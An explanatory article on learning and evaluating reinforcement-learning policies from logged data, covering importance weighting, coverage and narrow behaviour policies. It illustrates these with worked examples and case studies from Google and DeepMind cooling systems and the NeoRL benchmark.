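# Insufficient exploration in reinforcement learning from logged data: narrow behaviour policies and small randomised traffic slices

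## What does it mean to learn a policy from logged data?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In the textbook version, the program acts, observes the result and adjusts. Companies that place advertisements or recommend clothes and music often instead record each decision their systems make under an existing rule, and engineers search those records for a better rule. Insufficient exploration is a common reason for this search to fail. If the existing rule chose nearly the same settings every time, the records contain almost no information about other settings, and adding more records of the same kind would not help.

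A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The behaviour policy, often called the logging policy, produced the actions in the log. The target policy is the new one to evaluate or learn. Coverage is how fully the log contains the situations and actions that the target policy would produce.

### What one record contains

A useful log record contains the situation, the action, the reward that followed, and the propensity, which is the probability with which the behaviour policy chose that action. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released about 26 million such records from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion shop, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. Coded features such as age, gender and past clicks describe the situation. In one sample row, the shop showed a user item 32 in the middle of three slots with a propensity of 0.0871, and the user clicked.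 In another, it showed item 25 in the left slot with a propensity of 0.0125, and the user did not click. A uniform draw from 80 items would give each item a propensity of 0.0125.

The log doesn't record how the user would have responded to items that weren't shown. A click on item 32, for example, doesn't show whether the user would have clicked on item 33. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, once somebody has labelled a photograph "cat", an engineer can mark any guess about it right or wrong. Researchers call the partial feedback in logs bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he played. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe the resulting data as both biased and incomplete, because actions that the old system favoured are over-represented and feedback on the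 rest is missing.

### Why not try the new policy live?

Running the new policy on real users would supply the missing outcomes, usually through an A/B test, which splits users at random between the old system and the new one. This is risky when the policy is still in training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes software built at Meta that bids in advertising auctions with advertisers' money. The researchers considered an under-trained agent unsafe even on a small fraction of traffic, because at some scales a slightly sub-optimal policy can lose the company millions of dollars within hours. In medicine, there are also ethical objections. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) say that most real reinforcement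 learning problems are offline because experiments in the task environment are often unsafe, illegal or expensive.

Live tests are also scarce, even where they would do no harm. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on advertising for Microsoft's search engine Bing, found in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that each test needed a complete implementation of the change and typically a couple of months, and that the volume of traffic limited the number of tests. Companies with more users still face this limit. Meta's chief executive told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that the company's advertising team already had more good ideas than groups of people to test them on, with each test needing hundreds of thousands or millions of users. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments in a year on the home screen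 of the company's mobile app alone. In the two divisions that run about 80% of Spotify's experiments, only about 12% find an improvement worth shipping. Spotify considers many of the others informative, but they still use up traffic. An estimate from old records uses no new traffic and could rule out some weak candidates beforehand. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) write in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that a streaming service normally evaluates each candidate for its home page offline before testing it live.

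### The importance-weighted estimator

Comparing the average reward of each action in the log can mislead when the choice of action depended on the situation. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. But surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall success rate because doctors had used it for most of the small stones, which were easier to treat.

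The standard correction gives each record an importance weight, which is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the propensity. With n records, where record i has situation xᵢ, action aᵢ, reward rᵢ and propensity pᵢ, the estimated value of a target policy π is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ) · rᵢ

An action that the target policy would take more often than the behaviour policy did counts for more, and one that it would take less often counts for less. To see why the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, write b(a|x) for the behaviour policy's probability of action a in situation x, and r(x,a) for the mean reward. The expected contribution of one record from situation x is

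Σₐ b(a|x) · (π(a|x) / b(a|x)) · r(x,a)

= Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x,a)

and the second line is exactly what the target policy would earn there. The kidney figures show the correction at work. Doctors chose surgery for 87 of 357 patients with small stones and for 263 of 343 with large ones, so its propensity was about 0.24 for small stones and 0.77 for large. Dividing each success by its propensity and averaging over all 700 patients gives 83% for a policy of operating on everyone and 78% for a policy of operating on no one, the reverse of the raw comparison. The calculation assumes that stone size was the only influence on the doctors' choices that also affected recovery. A system that draws its actions at random, and stores the probabilities it used, needs no such assumption.

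The cancellation in the proof requires b(a|x) to be above zero wherever π(a|x) is. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this condition full support. Where it fails, some actions the target policy would take never appear in the log, so their terms drop out of the sum and the estimate is off by exactly the reward the target policy would have collected from them. More data does not shrink that error. A tiny positive propensity satisfies the condition, but it makes the weights very large and the estimate erratic.

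### Two situations, two actions

*Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization* (Langford, 2017), a set of slides from Microsoft Research, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose a website has equal numbers of morning and evening visitors and can show each visitor either news or sport. (The numbers are Langford's, but the labels are added here.) The current rule always shows news in the morning and sport in the evening.

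| | News | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | True reward 0.8, in the log | True reward 1.0, never logged, model's guess 0.5 |
| Evening | True reward 0.3, never logged, model's guess 0.5 | True reward 0.2, in the log |

One approach, called the direct method, is to fit a model that predicts the reward of every action in every situation, then take the action with the highest prediction. The model has data for two cells and fills the other two with a guess of 0.5, so it recommends news at all hours. Once the site follows that recommendation, it collects data on evening news, and the estimate drops to 0.3. The refitted model predicts 0.514 for morning sport and 0.014 for evening sport, so the recommendation stays the same. The site now earns 0.55 per visitor on average, when sport in the morning and news in the evening would earn 0.65. It will never find this out. When a guess is too high, the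 site acts on it and collects the data that corrects it, but a guess that is too low can last forever because the site may never try that action.

The importance-weighted estimator does no better on the original log. No record matches the best policy, so all the weights are zero, which makes the estimate zero.

Now suppose the site makes 10% of its decisions by coip flip. The usual choice then has a propensity of 0.95 and the other choice 0.05. Among 10,000 visitors, about 250 see sport in the morning and about 250 see news in the evening. Each of those records gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the estimate for the best policy is (250 × 20 × 1.0 + 250 × 20 × 0.3) / 10,000 = 0.65, which is correct. The coin flips don't reduce the average reward in this example, because the current rule picks the worse action at both times of day. A well-tuned production system usually picks the better action,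 so coin flips would probably reduce its average reward.

Reward models can still be useful. Saito and colleagues used 300,000 records from a uniformly random policy at the shop ZOZOTOWN to predict the click rate of another policy, whose true rate they knew. Weighting was more accurate than the direct method on two of the shop's three campaigns, but on women's clothing the direct method's error was only about a third of weighting's. The log had data on every item, so the reward model didn't have to predict clicks for items that had never been shown.

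### Evaluating a policy and learning one

So far we have discussed off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of a given target policy. Learning means searching a set of policies for the best one. In practice, evaluation can follow learning. Yin and colleagues give the example of traders who learn a strategy from past data and then backtest it before risking money. Evaluation can also be done without learning, as when doctors want to assess a treatment plan they wrote themselves.

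Learning a policy requires more of the log than evaluating one. The website has four fixed policies to choose from, and without any coin flips the estimator scores the current rule at 0.5, news at all hours at 0.4, sport at all hours at 0.1 and the best policy at 0. A learner that picks the highest score will keep the current rule, however long the log grows. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if engineers record the same outcomes as losses to minimise (one minus the reward, say), a policy that avoids every logged action has an estimated loss of zero, the best score possible. On the website that policy happens to be the best one, but it would have scored best whatever the true rewards in the empty cells were.

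The coverage a log needs depends on the guarantee one wants. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the log covers everything any candidate policy might do, from single-policy coverage, where it covers one good candidate. Yin and colleagues regard coverage of a single optimal policy as arguably the weakest assumption that still permits accurate learning. This assumption is much easier to satisfy than all-policy coverage, but nobody can check it in advance, because checking requires knowing which policy is optimal.

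### Single decisions and sequences

The website's choice for one visitor has no effect on who arrives next, which makes this a contextual bandit problem. Douglas and colleagues treat a home page with a single recommendation slot this way. In many other problems, each action changes the situation that follows. For example, when an advertising campaign has a fixed budget, money spent in the morning is not available in the afternoon. Korenkevych and colleagues therefore model each campaign as a sequence of bids, and they fault earlier bandit versions of the problem for ignoring what happens within the campaign. Treating a whole campaign as a single decision would also waste data, because thousands of time steps would yield only one data point.

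Offline reinforcement learning is learning a policy for sequences of decisions from a fixed log. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from online and classic off-policy reinforcement learning. Online learning updates a policy with data collected by that same policy. Classic off-policy learning also reuses older data, but each new version of the policy is still used to collect more. In the offline setting, the data is collected once, and the policy is run in the real environment only after training has ended.

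Coverage is harder to achieve here because the log has to contain the right situations as well as the right actions. Yin and colleagues express this as how often the target policy would reach a given situation and take a given action, divided by how often the behaviour policy did. Suppose a new bidding policy would spend little in the morning and have most of its budget left for the evening. If the old policy always spent evenly, the log contains no evenings that start with that much budget, and adding some randomness to the evening bids will not create any. Sequences of the target policy's actions also quickly become rarer as they get longer. If the behaviour policy chooses the target policy's action with probability 0.05 at every step, it will do so three times in a row about once in 8,000 attempts.

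According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the team on Meta's bidding project could not tell from the logs alone which saved version of the trained policy was best. They compared versions in an internal campaign simulator, then ran A/B tests on live traffic.

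## Why does a log gathered near current settings say so little about other settings?

The website in the last section chose between two actions. Many settings that engineers tune are numbers instead, such as the lowest price an advertising auction will accept or the amount a bidding program offers for a click. A log of such a setting usually contains some variation, but the variation is narrow, and even millions of records mostly don't make up for that.

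### How fast the weights grow

Suppose the current rule draws each setting from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. The target policy draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a higher mean. It needs some spread because a policy that always chose exactly 110 would match no record. If σ is the standard deviation and kσ is the gap between the two means, a target mean of 110 gives k = 2.

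Let z be the distance of a logged setting from the log's mean, measured in spreads. The log's density at z is proportional to exp(−z²/2) and the target's to exp(−(z − k)²/2). The importance weight is the ratio of the two:

w = exp(−(z − k)²/2) / exp(−z²/2) = exp(kz − k²/2)

When z has a standard normal distribution, the average of exp(tz) is exp(t²/2). With t = k, this gives an average weight of exactly 1. The squared weight is exp(2kz − k²), so with t = 2k its average is

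E[w²] = exp(−k²) · exp(2k²) = exp(k²)

The effective sample size turns this into a number of records. If independent rewards all have variance s², their weighted average has variance s² · Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of m rewards has variance s²/m. The two are equal when m = (Σw)² / Σw², and that m is the effective sample size. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, puts it as the number of records times the squared mean of the weights over the mean of their squares. For n records from the log above, that is

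n · 1² / exp(k²) = n · exp(−k²)

*Langevin Incremental Mixture Importance Sampling* (2016) gives a general formula for any two normal distributions, which reduces to the same exp(−k²) when the spreads are equal. The table applies it to a log of one million records. The last column uses a bound that Metelli, Faccio and colleagues proved in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018): the variance of the weighted estimate is at most the square of the largest possible reward, divided by the effective sample size.

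| Target's mean setting | k | Share of the log that remains | Effective records out of 1 million | Standard error is at most (rewards from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1 | 37% | 368,000 | 0.002 |
| 110 | 2 | 1.8% | 18,300 | 0.007 |
| 115 | 3 | 0.012% | 123 | 0.09 |
| 120 | 4 | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 3 |

With a million logged records, a target 10% above the current setting is still easy to evaluate. At 20% above, about 9 million logged records are equivalent to only one record collected under the target policy. The target policy would choose a setting of 120 or higher half the time, but only about 32 of the logged settings are that high. The estimate for half of its decisions therefore depends on those 32 records, and mostly on the few with the largest weights.

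The derivation simplifies by treating the weights as fixed numbers, whereas in a real log the reward and the weight both depend on the setting, as Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo*. He also reports a less demanding requirement, due to Chatterjee and Diaconis, which for these two distributions is exp(k²/2) records. At k = 4 that is about 3,000 records, far fewer than 9 million. Results are very likely to be poor with many fewer records than this, but the number that guarantees a good result is trillions of times larger. The exponent also still contains k², so a target 30% above the current setting (k = 6) raises the requirement to 66 million records.

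An effective sample size computed from the logged weights can hide the problem because it can be far too high. At k = 4, most of the average squared weight comes from settings near 140, eight spreads above the log's mean, and no realistic log contains settings that high. For a million records, the computed value would typically be in the tens or low hundreds, while the true figure is 0.1.

Changing several settings at once shrinks the useful share of the log further, because the squared distances add up. If a target moves ten independent settings by one spread each, the effective sample size is exp(−10) of the log, or about one record in 22,000. Owen simulated a software project of ten tasks with random durations to estimate the chance that it would take more than 70 days, which happened in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary runs. To produce more late finishes, he made every task four times as long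 on average, then reweighted the results to match the original durations. These 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run carried 43% of the weight. When he lengthened only the four tasks that set the finish date, 200,000 runs gave an effective sample size of about 7,470.

A wider log helps a great deal. If the current rule had a spread of 10 instead of 5, and the target still had a mean of 120 and a spread of 5, the general formula would give 6.7%, or one record in 15.

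But how much variation a log needs depends on the target policy. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that chose evenly among the ten best. They compared a log that covered all 10,000 items evenly with one that covered only the ten items that looked best in noisy estimates. The narrow log gave as accurate an estimate with 1,000 records as the even log did with 100,000. An even log of 1,000 records contains, on average, only one recommendation that the target would have made. A narrow log is therefore fine for evaluating policies that choose only items it covers, and a team that makes only small adjustments may not notice a problem.

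### When the action follows from the situation

So far the setting has varied at random. In many production systems it depends on the situation instead, as the choice of surgery depended on the size of the kidney stones. Statisticians call this confounding.

Bottou and colleagues found that the apparent effect of a top ad on the ad below it reversed when they accounted for the second ad's own estimated chance of a click. They took 4,000 Bing search pages with at least two ads in the main column and divided them by the system's estimate of how likely a click on the top ad was. Users clicked the second ad on 6.2% of pages where the top ad had a low estimate and 7.5% where it had a high one. The researchers then also split the pages by the second ad's estimate. Where that estimate was low, users clicked the second ad on 5.1% of pages with a low estimate for the top ad and 4.8% of pages with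 a high one. Where it was high, the rates were 18.1% and 15.6%. Their most likely explanation is that people who search intending to buy click more on every ad. They add that some other unrecorded influence could reverse the conclusion again.

The Bing log at least contained pages of all four kinds. If the action is a fixed function of the situation, there is nothing to split. Take a hotel that charges $100 a night plus $10 for each point on a demand index from 0 to 10, and whose log shows average bookings of 30 plus 2 per point. Here are two explanations:

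- Price has no effect, and each point of demand brings 2 more bookings.
- Each point of demand brings 7 more bookings, and each extra dollar loses half a booking, so the $10 increase takes 5 of them away.

Both predict the same bookings on every night in the log. If the hotel added $20 to all its prices, the first predicts no change and the second predicts a loss of 10 bookings a night. Both would fit another ten years of records under the same formula equally well. A cooling plant that always runs harder on hotter days produces the same kind of log.

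Adding random changes to the price helps distinguish the two explanations, and larger changes do so in fewer nights. Suppose the hotel adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of σ dollars to each price. In a linear regression with n nights, the standard error of the price effect is about s/(σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of bookings around the prediction. If s is 5 bookings and n is 100 nights, a σ of $1 gives a standard error of 0.5 bookings per dollar, which is as large as the effect in the second explanation. A σ of $10 gives 0.05. To get the same precision with a σ of $1, the hotel would need 10,000 nights, or about 27 years.

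Variation that isn't random can also mislead. If the manager raises prices whenever there is a concert in town, prices go up on nights when more people want a room. But if the log has no column for concerts, prices will seem to vary freely at a given level of demand. For this reason Bottou and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs data from an experiment with active randomisation.

### Sequences of decisions

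When decisions come in sequences, the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at its steps. If the setting at each step is drawn independently, and the target shifts the mean of that draw by k standard deviations every time, the mean squared weights also multiply, so the effective sample size over H steps is n · exp(−Hk²).

Shifting a setting by half a spread in a single decision leaves exp(−0.25), or 78%, of the log's effective size. The same shift at each of 20 steps leaves exp(−5), or 0.7%, so 10,000 logged sequences are about as informative as 67 would be with no shift. To keep a tenth of the log's effective size, the target can shift each setting by at most a third of a spread over 20 steps, or at most 0.15 of a spread over 100 steps.

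In most problems the shift varies from one situation to another. Metelli and colleagues' bound for this case raises the mean squared weight in the worst situation to the power H, and they consider it extremely conservative. Some estimators weight each reward only by the actions that came before it. This helps with early rewards, but the last reward is still weighted by the full product.

Like the bidding policy that saved its budget for the evening, a new ordering policy leads to situations that are rare in the log. For example, a warehouse might have steady demand and daily orders that vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 units. This variation accumulates, so after 20 days the logged stock levels have a standard deviation of about 45 units (10 × √20). A target policy that orders 5 more units each day ends up with 100 extra units, which is 2.2 standard deviations above the log's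 average. Only about 1.3% of the logged sequences reach that level. If an analyst ignores the order history and weights each record by its stock level alone, the effective share of the log on day 20 is still exp(−5). Random demand would widen the range of stock levels and help somewhat, but a real ordering rule would probably narrow it by ordering less when stock was high.

### Why the best-looking setting is often an error

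A program that learns a policy compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest estimate. This favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too high, and those are most common where there is little data.

Suppose the incumbent setting earns 0.50, which the log measures accurately, and 100 unlogged settings each earn 0.40. A model predicts the rewards of those 100 settings with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. The predictions are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 0.65, so the program picks that setting and earns 0.40 instead of 0.50. The highest prediction tends to rise further above the true reward as the number of unlogged settings grows.

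Weighted estimates have a similar flaw. Metelli and colleagues note that a learner with enough freedom would put as much probability as possible on the single best outcome in the data, where the estimate is unreliable.

When decisions are made in sequence, such errors also spread to actions that have plenty of data. Many algorithms estimate a Q-value, the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation and acting well afterwards. To update a Q-value, the algorithm adds the logged reward to the highest Q-value in the next situation. That highest value may belong to an action that nobody took there. If it is too high, the update copies the error back to the earlier action. In the example above, the maximum was 0.65 when the best true reward was 0.50. If an error of 0.15 enters at each of 20 steps, the value at the start is estimated at 13 when the best achievable total is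 10.

Extrapolation error is the error in a learner's predictions for actions missing from the log. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) cites experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues (2019) as a case where such errors grew in practice. An offline learner can't try an overrated action and correct its estimate before deployment, so pessimistic algorithms lower the scores of actions the log covers poorly.

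### How coverage limits every algorithm

The last section compared how often a policy reaches a situation and takes an action there with how often the log contains that pair. Theorists call the largest such ratio the concentrability coefficient, which *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines for a policy π as

C^π = max over s, a of μ^π(s,a) / μ_D(s,a)

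Here μ^π(s,a) is the policy's frequency for situation s and action a, and μ_D(s,a) is the data's. For the best policy on the news and sport website, the coefficient was 20 with the coin flips and infinite without them. Because the coefficient is a worst case, it can be a much stricter measure than the effective sample size. For two normal distributions with equal spreads, any difference in their means makes it infinite, because the weight keeps growing in the tail. It works better for finite lists of actions, or for settings with fixed upper and lower limits.

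For a single decision, if a policy always takes an action that makes up a fraction 1/C of a log of n records, only n/C records can be used to estimate its reward directly. The standard error of that estimate is s√(C/n), where s is the standard deviation of the action's reward, so a coefficient C that is twenty times larger requires twenty times as much data for the same accuracy.

A similar limit applies to sequences of decisions. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that on the hardest problems, every algorithm falls short of the best policy by at least an amount proportional to √(C*·|S|·H/K). C* is the coefficient of the best policy, |S| the number of situations, H the number of steps and K the number of logged sequences. In the proof's problems, one action in each situation slightly raises the chance of moving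 to a good final state. The behaviour policy chooses evenly among about C* actions, so the log has too few records of the good action to tell it apart from the others.

If the coefficient is infinite, no amount of data is enough. Two hypothetical worlds show why. In both, the incumbent action earns 0.5 and the behaviour policy never takes the alternative, which would earn 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Both worlds produce the same log, so any algorithm must choose the alternative with the same probability p in both. It loses 0.5(1 − p) on average in the first world and 0.5p in the second. These losses add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, however many records the log contains.

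*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for problems with a finite table of situations and actions, algorithms that first estimate a model of the environment already reach the best possible accuracy for offline data. Improving on that accuracy requires either further assumptions or better coverage. An offline learner can't improve coverage itself, because it has only the data already in the log (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

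Large problems have too many situations for a table, so engineers fit a formula or a neural network that predicts values from features of the situation. This can fail to fill the gaps in a log, even when coverage is good and the candidate formulas include the correct one. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved it. In the paper's construction, there are two actions, no policy has a coefficient above 16, and the learner chooses between only two candidate value functions. Even so, the number of records that any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations, which can be arbitrarily large. The log in this construction includes situations that no policy could ever reach, and these create misleading correlations.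 A second theorem covers logs gathered by running policies. For these logs, the number of records needed grows either as a power of the number of situations, or exponentially in the coefficient or in the effective length of the task.

Wang and colleagues obtained a steeper bound with a weaker form of coverage. They assumed that the value of every policy is exactly linear in d features, and that the data covers every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. Estimating the value of one policy over H steps can still take on the order of (d/2)^H records. With ten features, that is about 10 million records for ten steps and about 95 trillion for twenty. An error in the estimate for a late step multiplies at each earlier step. The log covers all the features but not all the combinations of situation and action, and the linear formula doesn't reliably fill in the missing ones.

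These theorists designed their problems to be as hard as possible, and learning from a typical bidding or recommendation log may be much easier. Still, the results rule out a general guarantee that a flexible enough model will make up for missing data.

### Which assumptions allow extrapolation

For single decisions, a log is much more useful for predicting rewards at distant settings if the effect of the setting is linear. Suppose the reward is a straight-line function of the setting, and the log contains n records in which the setting varies at random. A prediction k standard deviations from the mean setting then has a standard error of s√((1 + k²)/n), where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the reward. This is as precise as averaging n/(1 + k²) records gathered at the target setting. At k = 4, the log is therefore worth one record in 17, compared with one in 9 million using weighting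 alone. Wang and colleagues likewise note that ordinary least squares works under their assumptions when there is only one step.

A straight line fitted to the log can predict badly at distant settings if the true relationship is curved. If the true curve departs from the line by 0.01 at one standard deviation from the mean, and the departure grows with the square of the distance, it reaches 0.16 at four standard deviations. An analyst could easily miss the curvature in the log, where nearly all the data lies within two standard deviations. It is safer to assume only that the reward can't change by more than L per unit of the setting, but this gives a range instead of a single prediction. At a distance D from a well-measured setting, the reward lies within L × D of the measured reward. For a setting far from the log, that range may be too wide to be useful.

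Knowledge of how the system works can also replace data. Bottou and colleagues describe replaying a log, which means running old inputs through a changed system. Replay works when engineers know every link between the change and the result. Advertising auctions follow written rules, so engineers can recompute which ads would have cleared a higher minimum price, but not whether users would have clicked on the resulting page, since no user saw it.

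For sequences of decisions, the usual guarantees require completeness as well as a correct formula, according to Foster and colleagues. Completeness means that updating any candidate value function once produces a function that is also a candidate. If completeness holds and the log covers all policies well, the number of records needed does not depend on the number of situations. But completeness is hard to secure, because adding a single function to the candidates can break it. Wang and colleagues found, for linear values, that without completeness the log has to come from a policy quite close to the target.

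## What happened when systems were trained on routine logs and on deliberately varied ones?

If a cooling plant always runs harder on hotter days, as in the last section's example, its log can't separate the effect of the cooling from the effect of the weather. Engineers at Google and at its AI laboratory DeepMind both ran into this problem in real buildings. The Google team also measured its consequences by fitting the same kind of model to a routine log and to deliberately varied data, then letting each version cool a data centre.

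### Three hours of random changes and a week of routine data

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, studied cooling on the server floor of a large Google data centre. Dozens of air handling units blow air past pipes of chilled water and into the aisles between the server racks. Each unit has two controls, fan speed and the opening of a water valve. The aim is to keep aisle temperature and air pressure close to their targets while using little fan power and water.

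The researchers' program used a linear formula to predict temperatures and pressures from recent readings and from the settings of nearby units. Every 30 seconds it searched for the sequence of settings with the best predicted balance of accuracy and cost, applied the first step, and started again. The formula's coefficients had to come from data, and the researchers tried three sources:

- Random changes: 3 hours in which every fan and valve followed its own random walk.
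- Routine log: a week of data from the existing controllers, which is 56 times as much.
- Own choices: 3 hours in which the program ran the floor on its current best estimate of the coefficients and kept updating that estimate.

The random walk followed this rule, where u[t] is the setting of one fan or valve at step t:

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with v drawn evenly from −Δ to Δ

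Every 30 seconds, each setting moved up or down by a random amount of at most Δ, and the outer terms kept it within a range the researchers considered safe. Without those limits, the 360 small steps in three hours would typically move a setting about 11Δ from its starting point (√360 × Δ/√3). The settings moved independently of each other and of the temperature, so the formula could separate their effects.

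The existing controllers had produced almost no such variation. They held the air leaving each unit at a fixed number of degrees above the temperature of the incoming water, and the more closely they did so, the less information the log contained about the effects of the fans and valves. If that number were 5, the formula "air temperature equals water temperature plus 5" would fit the log almost perfectly without any term for the fan or the valve. A program that relied on this formula would predict that adjusting the valve had no effect. Lazic and colleagues thought their model might have learned a relationship of this kind. They also noted that when temperatures barely move, a model can fit the data well by predicting no change.

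Each of the three models then controlled the floor for about a day. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, in the program's own units, counting only times and places where temperature and pressure were on target.

| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | Random changes | Routine log | Own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C or cooler | 0.7 or less | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
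| Warmer than 20.5 °C | 0.7 or less | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| 20.5 °C or cooler | More than 0.7 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Warmer than 20.5 °C | More than 0.7 | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All of these | All of these | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The model built from random changes had the lowest cost in all four conditions. The bottom row isn't quite a fair comparison, because the incoming water was somewhat warmer on the day of the third test. If all three models had faced the first model's mix of conditions, the average costs would have been 110.2 for the model built from random changes, 118.0 for the one built from the routine log (about 7% higher) and 137.1 for the one built from the program's own choices (about 24% higher).

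The 7% is less certain than the other figure. Each model ran for only one day, so nobody knows how much the cost would vary from day to day with the same model. Across all times and places, on target or not, the first two models cost nearly the same (115.9 and 116.6). But the routine-log model was on target only 77% of the time, against 86% for the model trained on random changes, so part of its disadvantage was poorer control.

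The third model did worst even though its data contained a wider range of settings than the routine log. The program that chose those settings had never tried one just to learn its effect. Earlier theory cited in the paper had shown that a controller acting on its best estimate can settle permanently on a wrong estimate. The same thing happened on the news and sport website when its system never tried the option it had underrated. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened on the server floor, but it suggests that variation isn't enough if it comes from the program's own estimates.

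Cooling with the model built from random changes cost 6% less than with the existing controllers when it regulated the same temperature as they did, and about 9% less when it regulated the aisle temperature directly. Not all of this gain came from better data, since the new program also coordinated all the units, which the old controllers had adjusted one by one. With cool water and a light load, the old controllers were still cheaper.

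### Chiller plants whose models ignored the controls

DeepMind and Trane, a company that makes building-management systems, used a similar idea at two other sites. One was a university campus and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). At each site, a chiller plant cools water for the air conditioning. Trane's fixed rules determined which machines ran and set their target temperatures and flow rates.

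The team had less than a year of data from those rules. The rules were deterministic, and many of the settings never changed in the log. The team trained neural networks to predict energy use from sensor readings and 12 control settings. The predictions were accurate on the log, but often they didn't change at all when the researchers changed the settings. Because the settings hardly varied in the log, a network could predict energy use well from the sensor readings alone. But the control program compared up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes by their predicted energy use, so the predictions had to reflect the settings' effects.

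The usual measure of prediction error couldn't reveal the fault, so the team wrote tests for it. Each test took one record, changed one setting, kept everything else fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expected. For example, one test moved a chiller's temperature target half a degree Fahrenheit up or down from 42. Another changed the number of chillers. At a cooling load of about 200 tons (roughly 700 kilowatts), two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less. The team collected a few dozen such relationships from cooling experts and from careful analysis of the old data, then combined the tests into one score:

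score = average over relationships r of [average over records of |predicted change − expected change| / norm_r]

Here norm_r puts the different relationships on a common scale. A lower score is better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. But it can only be as good as the expectations behind it, since a surprising but real effect of some setting would count as an error.

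The team's first remedy was to give each network fewer inputs. For each prediction, they started with the settings that directly affected it and added a few important sensor readings, leaving out known confounders. In total, they kept 50 of the 176 available readings. This improved the test scores considerably but sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted.

The networks still hadn't learned some relationships, such as how the number of condenser water pumps affected total energy use, although these pumps consume a lot of power. The team then discarded the data from Trane's rules, which was about ten times as plentiful, and trained only on data from their own program. That program occasionally explored, favouring settings whose predicted energy use was low but uncertain. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that the old rules had tied the settings so closely to conditions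 that the networks couldn't separate the effects of the two.

In three-month live tests at each site, cooling used 9% and 13% less energy under the program than under Trane's rules, which engineers had already tuned. The program and the rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes the 9% saving to the campus and the 13% saving to the mixed-use building, and classes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

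Nobody knows how much of the saving came from discarding the routine data. To find out, the team would have had to run a second version, trained on all the data, through the same range of weather, and the trials were too short for that. Savings grew over time at one site, possibly because more exploratory data improved the model, but the team also fixed software during the trial, and the autumn weather left more room for savings. The Google experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of varied data, even though it was much shorter.

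### Benchmarks built from cautious policies

Simulators allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can collect logs in several ways and test the resulting policies as often as they like. In *NeoRL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier benchmarks made offline reinforcement learning look too easy. Those benchmarks often included data from programs that were still learning and so took many random actions, whereas logs from a working power network or shop contain few unusual actions.

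The benchmark has 52 tasks, including stock trading, energy storage in buildings and sales promotions. The researchers trained policies to about 25%, 50% and 75% of an expert's performance and collected logs from each. On simulated robots, the policy took its standard action 80% of the time and a random action near it the other 20%. In simulators that were already unpredictable, such as one of industrial machinery, the policy always took its standard action.

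The researchers then used seven learning methods to train policies on these logs. The simplest was behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. Even when the researchers picked the best version of each policy by testing it in the simulator, the other six methods did not beat cloning in 152 of 312 comparisons. Only conservative Q-learning, which gives low scores to actions missing from the log, was significantly better than cloning overall. When the researchers instead picked versions using logged data, as a company without a simulator would have to, cloning and the original policy without its random variation had the two best average ranks.

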